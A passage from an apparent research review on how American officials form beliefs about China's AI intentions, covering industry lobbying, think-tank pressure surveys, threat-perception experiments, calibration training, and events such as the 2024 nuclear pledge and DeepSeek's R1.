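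It is harder to show that any of this changed what officials believed. Responsible Statecraft reports that Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who opposes AI regulation, has said that policymakers stop favouring regulation and start talking about beating the Chinese once he brings up China. He was describing his own persuasiveness, and a politician who agrees that America must win may not have learned anything about China's intentions. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, offers less self-interested evidence. Industry witnesses linked unfettered AI development to American values, and several senators then made the same link. This sequence is consistent with persuasion, but the senators could already have held the view and welcomed a witness who shared it.

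Three accounts of this lobbying also take much of their analysis from one team, so they are not three independent confirmations. The Transformer article draws on a forthcoming paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Responsible Statecraft quotes Hashim as saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China because it works. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that US-associated actors constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The paper compares the technology industry to earlier groups that had privileged information, stood to gain from rivalry and exaggerated foreign threats.

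A literature review by He and Heeks attributes the idea of an "AI cold war" largely to state actors and policy pundits who see dual-use AI as vital to national security. Critics cited in the review say the idea also serves technology firms and defence contractors. Both explanations could be right, since a sales pitch about China works best on officials who are already worried.

An interested party may still be correct. Transformer accepts that some of those who warn of a race are true believers with legitimate concerns. If a firm that sells to the Pentagon would warn that China is racing whether or not it is, the warning is weak evidence, like the speech in the earlier Bayes example. But the firm may also have tested Chinese models or lost engineers to Chinese competitors, and an official can check such evidence without trusting the firm's motives.

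China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has since given Altman's old claim a little support by mentioning the exploration of ways to develop general AI. Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed to any particular approach, and the Chinese term may again mean general-purpose AI. Even if it means artificial general intelligence, a line in a 2026 plan isn't evidence that China had a crash programme in 2017.

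Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes an event where Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, replied that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but that there was also an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Neither disputed that there was a race, so a senator listening to them would not have learned whether China was in one.

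### Who gets hired and who testifies

Ideas also reach governments through the people they hire. Transformer describes how this happened under Biden. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's plans and progress should worry Americans. Some of the people who later shaped the chip controls had worked for that commission or for CSET. After ChatGPT appeared, key members of the administration grew more concerned about AGI. It became popular in their circles to think that AGI would come soon and suddenly, and that whoever got it first would gain lasting dominance.

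Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The outlet Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder. Transformer therefore had some reason to treat this network leniently but included it anyway, which makes that part of its account more credible.

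The Trump administration hired from other circles. David Sacks, its first AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, an adviser, were both technology investors. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Helberg, who had said that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state and is also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence contractor. Officials weighing his claim should know about that connection, though it doesn't show that he made the claim for Palantir's benefit.

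The change in the government's view of the race may therefore have come more from hiring than from new evidence about China. Officials' beliefs about the technology also seem to affect what they think Beijing wants. Someone who expects AGI to be decisive and to arrive soon will probably assume that any serious rival is pursuing it. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's, and someone who agrees will probably assume that Beijing wants the reverse. In either case, Americans may be attributing to Beijing the goal they would have in its place.

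Congress does hear from people who question the race framing. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, Chan repeated the argument from his Brookings analysis that China is running several AI races, but he acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI.

Congress also hears the opposite view. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* describes a hearing at which Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, testified that "we are in a race, and the stakes could not be higher". The chairman, John Moolenaar, asked why China was so desperate for American-designed chips and answered that AI was already transforming war, government and business. That would explain why almost any country wanted the chips, so it doesn't help show whether China wants them for an AGI programme or a cloud-computing service.

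### Pressure from colleagues

Advisers may also adjust what they say to suit their colleagues. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, looked for this among American foreign policy professionals, surveying 495 in 2023 and interviewing 55 between 2023 and 2024. They asked about China in general, not AI, but many of the people who advise on China's AI aims work in the same organisations.

Researchers emailed a survey to 7,841 people listed on the websites of 102 think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and 6.3 per cent completed it. Only 15 respondents worked for the US government at the time, although 43 per cent had some government experience. The study is therefore mostly about people who advise officials, used to be officials or might become officials.

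Cerny and Truex asked whether respondents or their colleagues had ever experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy. Of the 495 respondents, 108 said yes, or about 22 per cent. In the abstract, they describe this as roughly one in four noting pressure to be more hawkish, which overstates the result because the question covered pressure in any direction. Of the 75 examples respondents gave, 60 involved pressure to be more hawkish. If the same proportion held for all 108, about 86 respondents, or 17 per cent of the total, would have reported hawkish pressure.

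The low response rate adds more uncertainty. If people who had experienced pressure were twice as likely as others to answer, because the subject mattered to them, the true share would be about 12 per cent instead of 22. If they were half as likely to answer, because they were afraid of being identified, it would be about 36 per cent.

Direct censorship was unusual, and most interviewees felt able to say what they thought. They more often described a general sense that hawkish views were the safest for a career, especially for anyone who hoped to work in government. One respondent had been warned not to look like a "panda-hugger", and Chinese American interviewees often worried that people would question their loyalty. At one think tank, senior staff suggested changes that would have made a paper portray China as more threatening than its author believed it was, and the author resisted.

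Respondents with milder views of China reported pressure more often. About 34 per cent of the least confrontational quarter did so, compared with 16 per cent of the most confrontational quarter. This may be because the pressure was mostly hawkish, but people who disagree with the prevailing view may also be quicker to interpret ordinary criticism as pressure.

#### The experiment with names

Cerny and Truex also ran an experiment to see whether people exaggerated their hawkishness. They told a random half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous, and told the other half that researchers at Princeton University and the Carter Center could see their answers and asked them to type their names. If people exaggerate to protect their reputations, those who gave their names should sound more hawkish.

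Across the whole sample, there was no clear difference between respondents who gave their names and those who did not. But among the 108 who had reported pressure, those who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy, to want to contain it quickly and to favour defending Taiwan. These differences were about a quarter to half a point on five-point scales.

This is suggestive evidence that some people exaggerate, but it has several weaknesses:

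- Cerny and Truex describe the subgroup results as exploratory, and 108 people split into two groups is not many.
- They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name could have affected who admitted to it.
- People with friendlier views of China seem to have been more likely to quit when asked for their names. Their departure could make the named group look more hawkish even if nobody exaggerated, although Cerny and Truex argue that it should have made the measured effect smaller.
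- They had expected junior staff to change their answers most. Instead, senior staff rated China about five points lower on a 100-point scale when they gave their names, and junior staff showed no clear effect.

The lack of an overall effect isn't strong evidence that people speak freely either, because answering a question after being promised that only a few researchers will see the answer is much less intimidating than speaking with a future employer in the audience.

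#### What an official hears

The interviews suggest that advice can also mislead an official more subtly, when advisers present themselves as more hawkish than they are. One interviewee estimated that colleagues who are a five on a ten-point scale of hawkishness present themselves as a seven. The less hawkish interviewees described adjusting their language, while the hawks generally felt no need to. An official who hears a seven therefore can't simply subtract two points, because the speaker may be a sincere seven or a five who is exaggerating.

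More often, moderate advisers used what Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring. They began by agreeing that China is a threat, so that the audience would listen, and then argued for a milder policy. For example, an analyst who doubts that China is racing to AGI might open a memo on chip rules by calling the AI race vital to national security. A hurried reader may count the memo as another expert warning of a race.

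As a result, people in Washington may overestimate how hawkish their colleagues are. In the anonymous half of the survey, after weighting for party and other characteristics, about 34 per cent agreed that the United States must act quickly to contain China, and 43 per cent disagreed. About 78 per cent supported cooperating with China on shared concerns. Cerny and Truex had expected more hawkish answers. They suspect many professionals would also be surprised, but acknowledge that this is hard to prove.

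Several interviewees thought that people in Washington were too certain about Xi's timetable for Taiwan and had accepted claims about it with little hard evidence. One said that many believed he had set a date for an invasion. Another suggested that people have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because Congress is slow to pay for ships and weapons and it is therefore inconvenient to say that war isn't coming in 2027. A company or commission that wants money for AGI has a similar reason to say that China is close behind.

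Beliefs about threats are particularly likely to persist when they are hard to disprove. One interviewee described a campaign to stop American cities buying Chinese metro carriages because they might be used for spying. The interviewee thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. An analyst who doubts that China has a secret AGI project can't rule one out either, and may decide that it is safer to say nothing if colleagues treat "unlikely" as naive.

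None of this shows that the hawks are wrong, and several interviewees thought the government still underestimates the Chinese threat. A few respondents had felt pressure to be milder, and others recalled that hawks were the outsiders when Washington favoured trade with China. If conformity made that earlier optimism harder to question, it could help explain the overconfidence Kot found in the old export rules. The pressure seems to favour whichever view is dominant, so it can lead officials to underestimate a threat as well as overestimate it.

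Cerny and Truex also disclose that they are both Democrats and that people associate them with less confrontational views on China. They say this may have affected whom they could reach. They deliberately sought out conservatives for the interviews because only 6 per cent of survey respondents identified as Republicans.

### A 2026 survey on AI and national security

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed people closer to government and asked them directly about AI. From 30 April to 15 July 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues collected answers from 111 national security practitioners and experts, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. The median respondent had ten years of government experience. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built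 safely, supported the survey.

The results show a good deal of worry about adversaries but reveal little about what respondents think those adversaries want.

| Finding | What it leaves open about China's aims |
|---|---|
| 72% put misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats | Which adversary, and whether it wants AGI or only better weapons and cyberattacks |
| 54% expect AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China | Whether the cause would be Chinese aggression, American aggression or mutual fear |
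| 63% expect AGI-like systems by 2032 | Whether China is trying to build them |

The 54 per cent figure is easy to misuse because people who apply Jervis's spiral model and people who apply his deterrence model could both give this answer but would recommend opposite policies.

The figure is also imprecise. Even a random sample of 111 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 45 to 63 per cent. The sample was not random. People who have thought a lot about AI are probably more willing to answer over 70 questions about it, and more than 93 per cent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. A typical Defense Department official might have quite different views.

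Some answers suggest that respondents worry about more than hostile intent. They fear an accident more than any other nuclear outcome, including a deliberate act by an adversary. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. An official who put the chance at 75 per cent might want to slow AI development even if China had hostile aims, or might conclude that a careless rival would be as dangerous as a hostile one.

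Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Jervis's work on misperception but apply it mainly to beliefs about AI itself. In the foreword, IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, explain that the survey is about whether American institutions understand AI and can adapt to it, not whether they misjudge an adversary. It would be unfair to criticise the survey for not measuring what officials believe about Beijing, but others shouldn't cite it as evidence of those beliefs.

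### Questions that could be scored

A concern can be reasonable or unreasonable, but it is hard to judge as right or wrong. If officials worry about Chinese misuse of AI and none occurs, they were not necessarily mistaken, because they may have helped prevent it. To measure accuracy, researchers need beliefs they can check against later events.

For example, researchers could ask officials for the probability that Beijing will stop its leading companies from releasing their best models by the end of 2027. Over dozens of such questions, they could check whether events that officials gave a 70 per cent chance happened about 70 per cent of the time. These questions would test beliefs about China's actions, which are only a guide to its intentions, but they would at least show whether officials' theories of Beijing help them predict its behaviour.

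Researchers could also test congruence by asking American officials to predict how Chinese officials would rank a list of AI goals, such as economic growth, military strength and AGI, and then asking Chinese officials to rank the same list. They could do the reverse as well. Chinese officials might not be candid, particularly if they feared their superiors would see their answers, and the naming experiment suggests that some Americans might not be either.

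Researchers would also need to question the same people again after an important event. Cerny and Truex surveyed their respondents only once, as did Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, so neither survey can show whether anyone changed their mind when the evidence changed.

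## Experiments: does information change beliefs about a rival?

An experiment can show whether officials change their minds when they learn something new. Researchers could give a random half of a group of officials information about China's AI aims, such as the State Council's adoption targets, and then ask the whole group how likely it is that China is running a crash programme to get AGI first. Because the halves were chosen at random, a clear difference between their answers would be due to the information.

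Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether information changes governments' beliefs about a rival's AI intentions. The nearest experiments test how Americans respond to Chinese reassurance about infrastructure loans, how well officials judge their own knowledge, and what happens when people try to see a dispute from the other country's side. They concern rivalry and judgement in general, so their results might not hold for AI.

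The missing experiment would show whether officials' estimates had changed, but it would show whether they had become more accurate only if it used questions that researchers can score, like those suggested earlier.

### Four outcomes that can change separately

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Belief | Is China running a state crash programme to get AGI first? |
| Confidence | How sure are you of that answer? |
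| Threat perception | How dangerous is China's AI programme to the United States, from 0 to 6? |
| Policy preference | Should the United States start a crash programme of its own? |

A single probability shows both what someone believes about a yes-or-no question and how confident they are. An official who puts the chance of a Chinese crash programme at 90 per cent is nearly sure it exists. If new information lowers the figure to 60 per cent, the official is less confident but still thinks the programme probably exists.

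Threat perception can stay high after a belief changes. An official who becomes convinced that there is no crash programme may still worry about Chinese hacking tools, or about Alibaba reaching AGI by itself.

Policy preferences also depend on what the official thinks is at stake. In the racing game described at the start, racing was the better choice if the probability that the rival would race was above two thirds with one set of payoffs, or above about 15 per cent with another. An official whose estimate fell from 80 to 20 per cent would stop supporting a race under the first set but not under the second. In the second case, a researcher who measured only policy preferences would wrongly conclude that the official had learned nothing.

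### Can China reassure American experts?

In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) come closest to testing whether a message from Beijing changes how American officials see China. They surveyed 255 policymakers, 231 think tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022. The policymakers had worked on security, trade or development at assistant director level or above under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term.

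The survey was about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad. Respondents rated how much it threatened American interests on a scale from 0 to 6. Policymakers saw more threat than the other three groups, by between 0.82 and 1.07 points. Republicans saw more threat than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Among the experts, security specialists tended to see more threat than others, and East Asia specialists saw less.

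In the experiment, every respondent read that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called concerns about the initiative's activities in Africa overstated. A control group read only this, while the others also read one of three reasons, which Lin and Ralston modelled on things China has said or done.

| Type of signal | Reason that respondents read | Reported effect on threat perception |
|---|---|---|
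| Costly signal | China is waiving and restructuring African countries' debts | 0.50 lower among think tank researchers |
| Mutual gains | Africa can benefit, and so can the United States if it joins in | About 0.53 lower across Republican experts, security experts and East Asia experts |
| Fairness | The United States invests in Africa too, so China should be allowed to | About 0.23 higher among policymakers and the public |

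No signal reassured the policymakers as a group. Lin and Ralston suggest that the appeal to fairness backfired because Americans don't see China as an equal, so a request for equal treatment sounds like a challenge. They are more hopeful about the think tank researchers, whose response suggests to them that new information can influence views even if Washington's think tanks are an echo chamber. They may be right, but Cerny and Truex found that some advisers felt pressure to sound hawkish at work, so a researcher could say in a survey that a Chinese signal was reassuring and still leave it out of a policy paper.

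The experiment's costly signal also differs from those in the theory. Respondents read a foreign minister's claim about debt relief, and some may not have believed it. It is unclear whether the relief would have been too expensive for a hostile state. A state that waives a debt gives up influence over the borrower, but a state that restructures one may only be recovering money that the borrower couldn't have repaid on time.

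The control group also read Wang's denial, so the experiment measured the effect of adding a reason to that denial. It could not show whether the denial itself made participants more or less suspicious.

#### How much the small groups can show

Dividing 255 policymakers among four versions of the text leaves about 64 per version. If the groups were equal in size and the answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (a guess), the difference between two groups would have the following margins of error.

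| Sample | People per version | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 64 | ±0.52 |
| Think tank researchers | 58 | ±0.55 |
| Public | 483 | ±0.19 |

On these assumptions, the fairness effect of 0.23 is fairly solid for the public but could easily be due to chance for the policymakers. The 0.50 effect among think tank researchers is borderline. Lin and Ralston may have got more precise estimates by adjusting for respondents' characteristics, but 64 people is still a small sample.

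The same arithmetic limits what one can conclude from the lack of a detectable effect among policymakers. Debt relief could have lowered their threat perception by a third of a point without the survey detecting it. To show that policymakers respond differently from think tank researchers, Lin and Ralston would have needed the effects on the two groups to differ by about three quarters of a point. So the result doesn't establish that policymakers are unusually hard to reassure.

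The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Three signals and four samples make 12 comparisons, not counting separate analyses of Republicans or East Asia experts. If no signal had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would be statistically significant by the usual test. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiment before anyone relied on a particular effect.

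#### From ports to AI

Some of China's arguments about AI resemble the ones in the experiment. A ministry that accuses Washington of wanting a monopoly is appealing to fairness, and officials who say that Chinese AI will benefit everyone are appealing to mutual gains. If the results also hold for AI, the fairness argument would make American policymakers slightly more alarmed, and the mutual-gains argument might reassure some of the experts who advise them.

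But there are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to frontier AI. An AI laboratory can hide its best model more easily than a country can hide a port. An American who expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage also has more to lose from trusting China about AI than about African railways. The policymakers Lin and Ralston surveyed had served before the present contest over frontier AI. The survey took place weeks after ChatGPT appeared and included nobody in their capacity as a Biden administration official.

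Respondents also rated the threat from the initiative without saying what they thought China wanted from it. One think tank researcher who read about debt relief might have lowered their rating because China's aims seemed more benign. Another might have lowered it because a China giving up loans seemed less able to pursue the same aims.

Other experiments on threat perception are less encouraging. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) reports surveys of the public in the United States and China in early 2020 and mid-2023. The surveys prompted people to think about one factor that scholars expect to ease a security dilemma, such as economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's fear increases the other's. None of the prompts easily lowered threat perception.

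Real evidence about a rival could still succeed where these reminders failed. Telling people that defensive weapons exist doesn't show them that a rival has bought only defensive ones, and telling Americans that civilian and military AI can differ doesn't tell them which kind China is building. Bell and Quek's result is stronger evidence against relying on general arguments for calm than against presenting evidence about a particular rival.

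News about one's own side may also affect threat perception. Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in the United States and China in which feeling that one's state is powerful made other countries seem more threatening. He attributes this to a greater reliance on gut feeling. If the effect holds for AI, telling American officials that they are a year ahead of China might not calm them, even though it should make an immediate Chinese victory seem less likely.

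### Overconfidence and two minutes of training

Officials can also be more certain of a belief than their knowledge justifies. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) measured this overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were studying at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90 per cent of students took part, so the results don't depend on a few volunteers.

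Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Statements that officials rated 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time. When officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

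Officials were still overconfident when they expressed probabilities in words instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time. This matters for AI because an intelligence summary will more often describe a Chinese goal as "likely" than give a percentage.

Friedman also found that officials were too ready to believe whatever statement he put to them. For example, he asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110.

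An official who is asked only whether China is racing to AGI may therefore overestimate the probability that it is. Friedman recommends considering several explanations together. He points to American analysts in 2002 who concentrated on whether Iraq's imported aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium, when they were actually for rockets. For a new Chinese data centre, a manager could ask how likely it is to be an AGI project, a commercial cloud service or a wasteful local investment, and require the probabilities to add up to 100%.

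#### What the training changed

Friedman gave a random group of officials a short text before the survey. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, charted their errors, and said that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

He graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between an estimate and the truth, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and a lower score is better. Officials who read the text averaged 0.274 and those who didn't averaged 0.291, both worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent to every question.

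That is a good result for two minutes of training, but even the trained officials scored worse on average than someone who claimed to know nothing would have. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their excessive certainty lowered their scores more than this knowledge raised them.

About 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution. To see how caution helps, take a set of statements of which 58 per cent are true. Rating them all at 90 per cent gives a score of

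0.58 × (1 − 0.90)<sup>2</sup> + 0.42 × (0 − 0.90)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.346.

Rating them all at 60 per cent gives a much better score of 0.244, although the person has learned nothing about which statements are true.

Training can therefore improve an official's calibration without correcting the official's belief. An official who was 90 per cent sure that China has a secret AGI programme might say 60 per cent after the training. If there is no such programme, the official still wrongly thinks one is more likely than not. The training taught the official about people's judgement but provided no information about China.

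The change could still affect policy. At 60 per cent, the official would fall below the two-thirds threshold in the racing game and stop supporting a race. But the same advice would make a sceptic more worried. Friedman suggests treating unlikely statements as closer to 40 per cent likely than 10, because statements that officials rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. A sceptic who moved from 10 to 40 per cent would cross the lower threshold of about 15 per cent and start supporting a race.

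Friedman's correction works on average for a mixed list of questions but could be badly wrong for a rare event. If only one state in twenty would start a secret AGI programme in a given year, an official with no specific evidence about a rival should put the chance that it will do so that year at 5 per cent, even if officials are usually overconfident.

The officials took the survey only once, right after reading the text, so it is also unclear how long the training's effect lasts. And they answered quickly from intuition, whereas an intelligence agency reviews its assessments. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts on the Middle East, which found the forecasts too cautious. A warning against overconfidence could make such analysts' forecasts worse. Nicholas Miller examined 199 American intelligence judgements about nuclear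 proliferation and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over the years.

### Taking the other side's perspective

People often suggest that rivals would understand each other better if each tried to see the dispute from the other's position. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with matching experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They examined whether people interpret the other country's actions as the security dilemma predicts, and whether taking its perspective changes what they want their own government to do.

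Respondents in both countries, especially China, showed thinking consistent with the security dilemma. Taking the other side's perspective changed people's policy preferences, but often led them to favour escalation instead of cooperation. The study concludes that scholars have overstated how much empathy helps.

According to a summary in *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024), the effect of taking a rival's perspective depended on what people already believed, so two people considering the same action could move in opposite directions. Suppose two American officials try to imagine how Beijing sees the chip controls. One thinks China's leaders are frightened and concludes that tighter controls would provoke them. The other thinks they want dominance, imagines them planning to break free of the controls, and concludes that Washington should tighten them before that happens.

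The second official could have understood China correctly and still escalated, since seeing a hostile rival more clearly should probably make a person more alarmed. Kertzer and his colleagues measured policy preferences, so they could show that perspective-taking often made people more hawkish, but not whether it made them more accurate.

Landau-Wells directly measured how accurately people judge others' fears, though on domestic issues. She asked about half of 839 Americans how dangerous they found either climate change or illegal immigration, and which of nine kinds of harm they feared from it, such as physical injury or financial loss. The others guessed how people who were concerned about the issue had answered. She could then compare the guesses with the real answers and with randomly generated ones.

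People who also found the issue dangerous guessed better than chance, but those who didn't share the concern did not. Their wrong answers were still closer to the truth than random ones, which suggests that they were trying. Party differences alone didn't explain their difficulty. Asking people to think about the worried group's emotions before guessing didn't clearly help.

Landau-Wells's study was close to a test of congruence. Its participants had no language barrier, no censorship and no reason to deceive anyone, but many still failed. An American official who doesn't find American AI dangerous may have similar trouble guessing why a Chinese official does.

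Perspective-taking has worked better in other settings. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* (Casler and Groves) argues that considering an issue from other states' perspectives increases Americans' support for international agreements, though party loyalty weakens the effect. Supporting an agreement is easier than trusting an armed rival, which may explain part of the difference. A US Army War College monograph by Abbe (2026) on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other also discusses the risks.

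### Officials, committees and first impressions

Many of these experiments used ordinary citizens, who don't make AI policy. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, with one result in each pair from a political elite and the other from a mass public, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Friedman likewise found that officials at the National War College were about as overconfident as 775 members of the public who took the same survey. These comparisons make evidence from the public more useful, but none of them concerned AI.

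Research on politicians suggests that evidence can change their beliefs. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran an experiment with members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, on two kinds of costly signal. One kind ties a leader's hands by making it more damaging to back down later, and the other uses up resources immediately. Both changed how resolved the politicians thought a state was. How credible they found the signals depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience.

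Resolve is a state's willingness to stand firm, which is different from what it wants. A government could convince its rivals that it would make great sacrifices to build AGI and still not show them what it would do with it. In the game in *Demonstrating Restraint*, sunk costs may also fail to reveal a state's intentions, because a hostile state may incur them as readily as a peaceful one.

Yoder and Haynes's laboratory test of Kydd's theory provides evidence on intentions. Reassuring signals had an effect in the direction Kydd predicts, but players cooperated less than his model predicts, and their response to the signals depended on how much they had trusted the other side beforehand. As the earlier Bayes example showed, that dependence isn't necessarily a mistake, but the shortfall in cooperation is harder to explain that way.

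Governments also make many important decisions in groups. Kertzer and three colleagues tested whether small groups judge a rival's resolve differently from individuals. The groups started with higher estimates of the rival's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived. The researchers suggest that a group's first impression may matter more than any later signal.

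If committees treat a rival's AI aims in the same way, what they hear first would matter a good deal. A cabinet first told that China is in an all-out AI race might barely react to later evidence that Beijing is concentrating on adoption. A government that first decided China wasn't racing might likewise be slow to notice if it began.

### Tests and exercises about AI itself

The closest experiment on AI dates from 2018 and provides little evidence about today's officials. Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* tested messages about an AI arms race in a survey of 2,000 Americans (*Appendix C*).

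All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a US security official who wanted to stay ahead of China, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on the same risk and on using AI for the good of all people.

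Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27 per cent drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. None of the articles much changed support for cooperating with China. Many people saw no conflict between the two policies, since 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment.

These results concern policy preferences. Zhang and Dafoe didn't ask respondents what China wanted, and they couldn't measure the effect of being told about a race because they told every respondent about it. Oddly, Musk's warning worked but Hawking's similar one didn't. This may be due to the messenger, to the appeal to common humanity distracting readers, or to chance.

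In the same survey, 52 per cent of Americans rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, and 46 per cent rated American research that highly. Separate groups of respondents rated the two countries. Zhang and Dafoe thought the public underrated both countries, which are leaders in AI research, and suggested testing how factual information about capabilities changes opinion.

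In a Pew Research Center survey described by Seth and Quaggin in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, more than a third of Americans named China as the world leader in AI. An experiment could correct such beliefs about capability fairly easily by showing people test results, but this would not settle what they think China intends to do with its models.

Discussion among experts can also expose people to new information. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build an AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States built one by 2035. The organisers gave them data on 35 earlier American innovations,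 including the computer and the atomic bomb.

On average, the participants put the chance at 34 per cent, with a range of uncertainty from 11 to 61 per cent. The organisers say that discussion mostly didn't move people far from their initial estimates. They also report an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.9, which means that the initial estimates predicted the final ones very well. That figure alone wouldn't rule out a large change, because the R<sup>2</sup> would be 1 if everyone had halved their estimate.

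The eleven participants were well informed and may have already known most of each other's arguments, so they may have had little reason to change their minds even if they weren't stubborn. They were also forecasting their own government's role, not a rival's aims. Their forecasts ranged widely, which suggests that even American specialists are very unsure of Washington's plans and that a Chinese analyst, judging from further away, would find the task hard.

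In simulation games, teams play governments or companies in an imagined AI race. The games may help officials notice how a defensive move looks to the opposing team. But they are weak evidence about a rival's aims, because an American playing China's leader can only act on what Americans already think China wants. Players who come away more worried about China may have picked up that worry from each other or from whoever wrote the rules.

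## Real events: did new information and direct talks correct beliefs?

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few sentences. Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have had more information than that, including a pledge on nuclear weapons, an unexpectedly good Chinese model and three summits in one year. What officials said and did after each is on the public record, but their beliefs are harder to establish because officials rarely say publicly that they were wrong about a rival.

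### The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons

R. David Edelman recalled the suspicion that the other side was putting AI on or near the nuclear button. Presidents Biden and Xi officially responded to that suspicion in November 2024 with a joint pledge "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The pledge addresses the fear that AI will decide to use nuclear weapons better than the fear that it will influence the people who decide. An AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend a response, and a leader with minutes to act on its warning would formally be in control but might have little real choice. In the same Brookings collection as Edelman's essay, Patricia Kim describes the two governments as promising to keep AI out of nuclear command and control systems altogether. That promise would have addressed more of the suspicion, but the wording Edelman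 quotes covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kim adds that carrying out and verifying the pledge will matter far more than the rhetoric.

Neither side could inspect the other's systems, so a government that had automated part of its nuclear forces could also have signed the pledge. Edelman gives a better reason to take it seriously, noting that Beijing had long avoided serious discussion of its nuclear posture. Its willingness to sign surprised specialists. The signing suggests that Chinese leaders were worried about combining AI with nuclear weapons, but it is weaker evidence of what they had already built.

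The pledge also came at the end of a long process. Edelman describes halting talks that people outside government kept going under administrations of both parties, when formal contact had all but ceased. He thinks such talks work when they deal with the technology and its actual uses. If so, much of the learning took place before November 2024, and the pledge resulted from corrected beliefs rather than causing them. But he names no official who changed their mind, and the two governments could have signed while still suspicious because the promise required little of them.

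### DeepSeek as news about capability

DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, released R1 in January 2025. The restrictions had been in place for more than two years, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said the aim was to "maintain as large a lead as possible". Ryan Hass, writing for Brookings, cites figures in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.3 per cent in 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

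Some Americans concluded that the controls had failed. Melanie Sisson of Brookings called R1's success a warning of how little Washington could achieve by trying to hold back Chinese technology. Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that month. He argued that cheaper training would help whoever had the most chips, which made the controls more important, and that Washington should have banned some of the chips DeepSeek used.

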